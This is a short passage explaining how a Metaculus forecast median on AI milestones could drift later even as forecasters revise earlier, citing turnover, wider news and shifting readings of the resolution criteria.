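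The forecasters may also not be the same people, since anyone can join or leave the site, and those who stayed saw much news besides benchmark records. Some may have changed their minds about how Metaculus would judge its criteria, a fixed set of tests that models can keep failing while they improve at other things. The median date could therefore have moved nine months later even if the group moved its forecast slightly earlier after every record.
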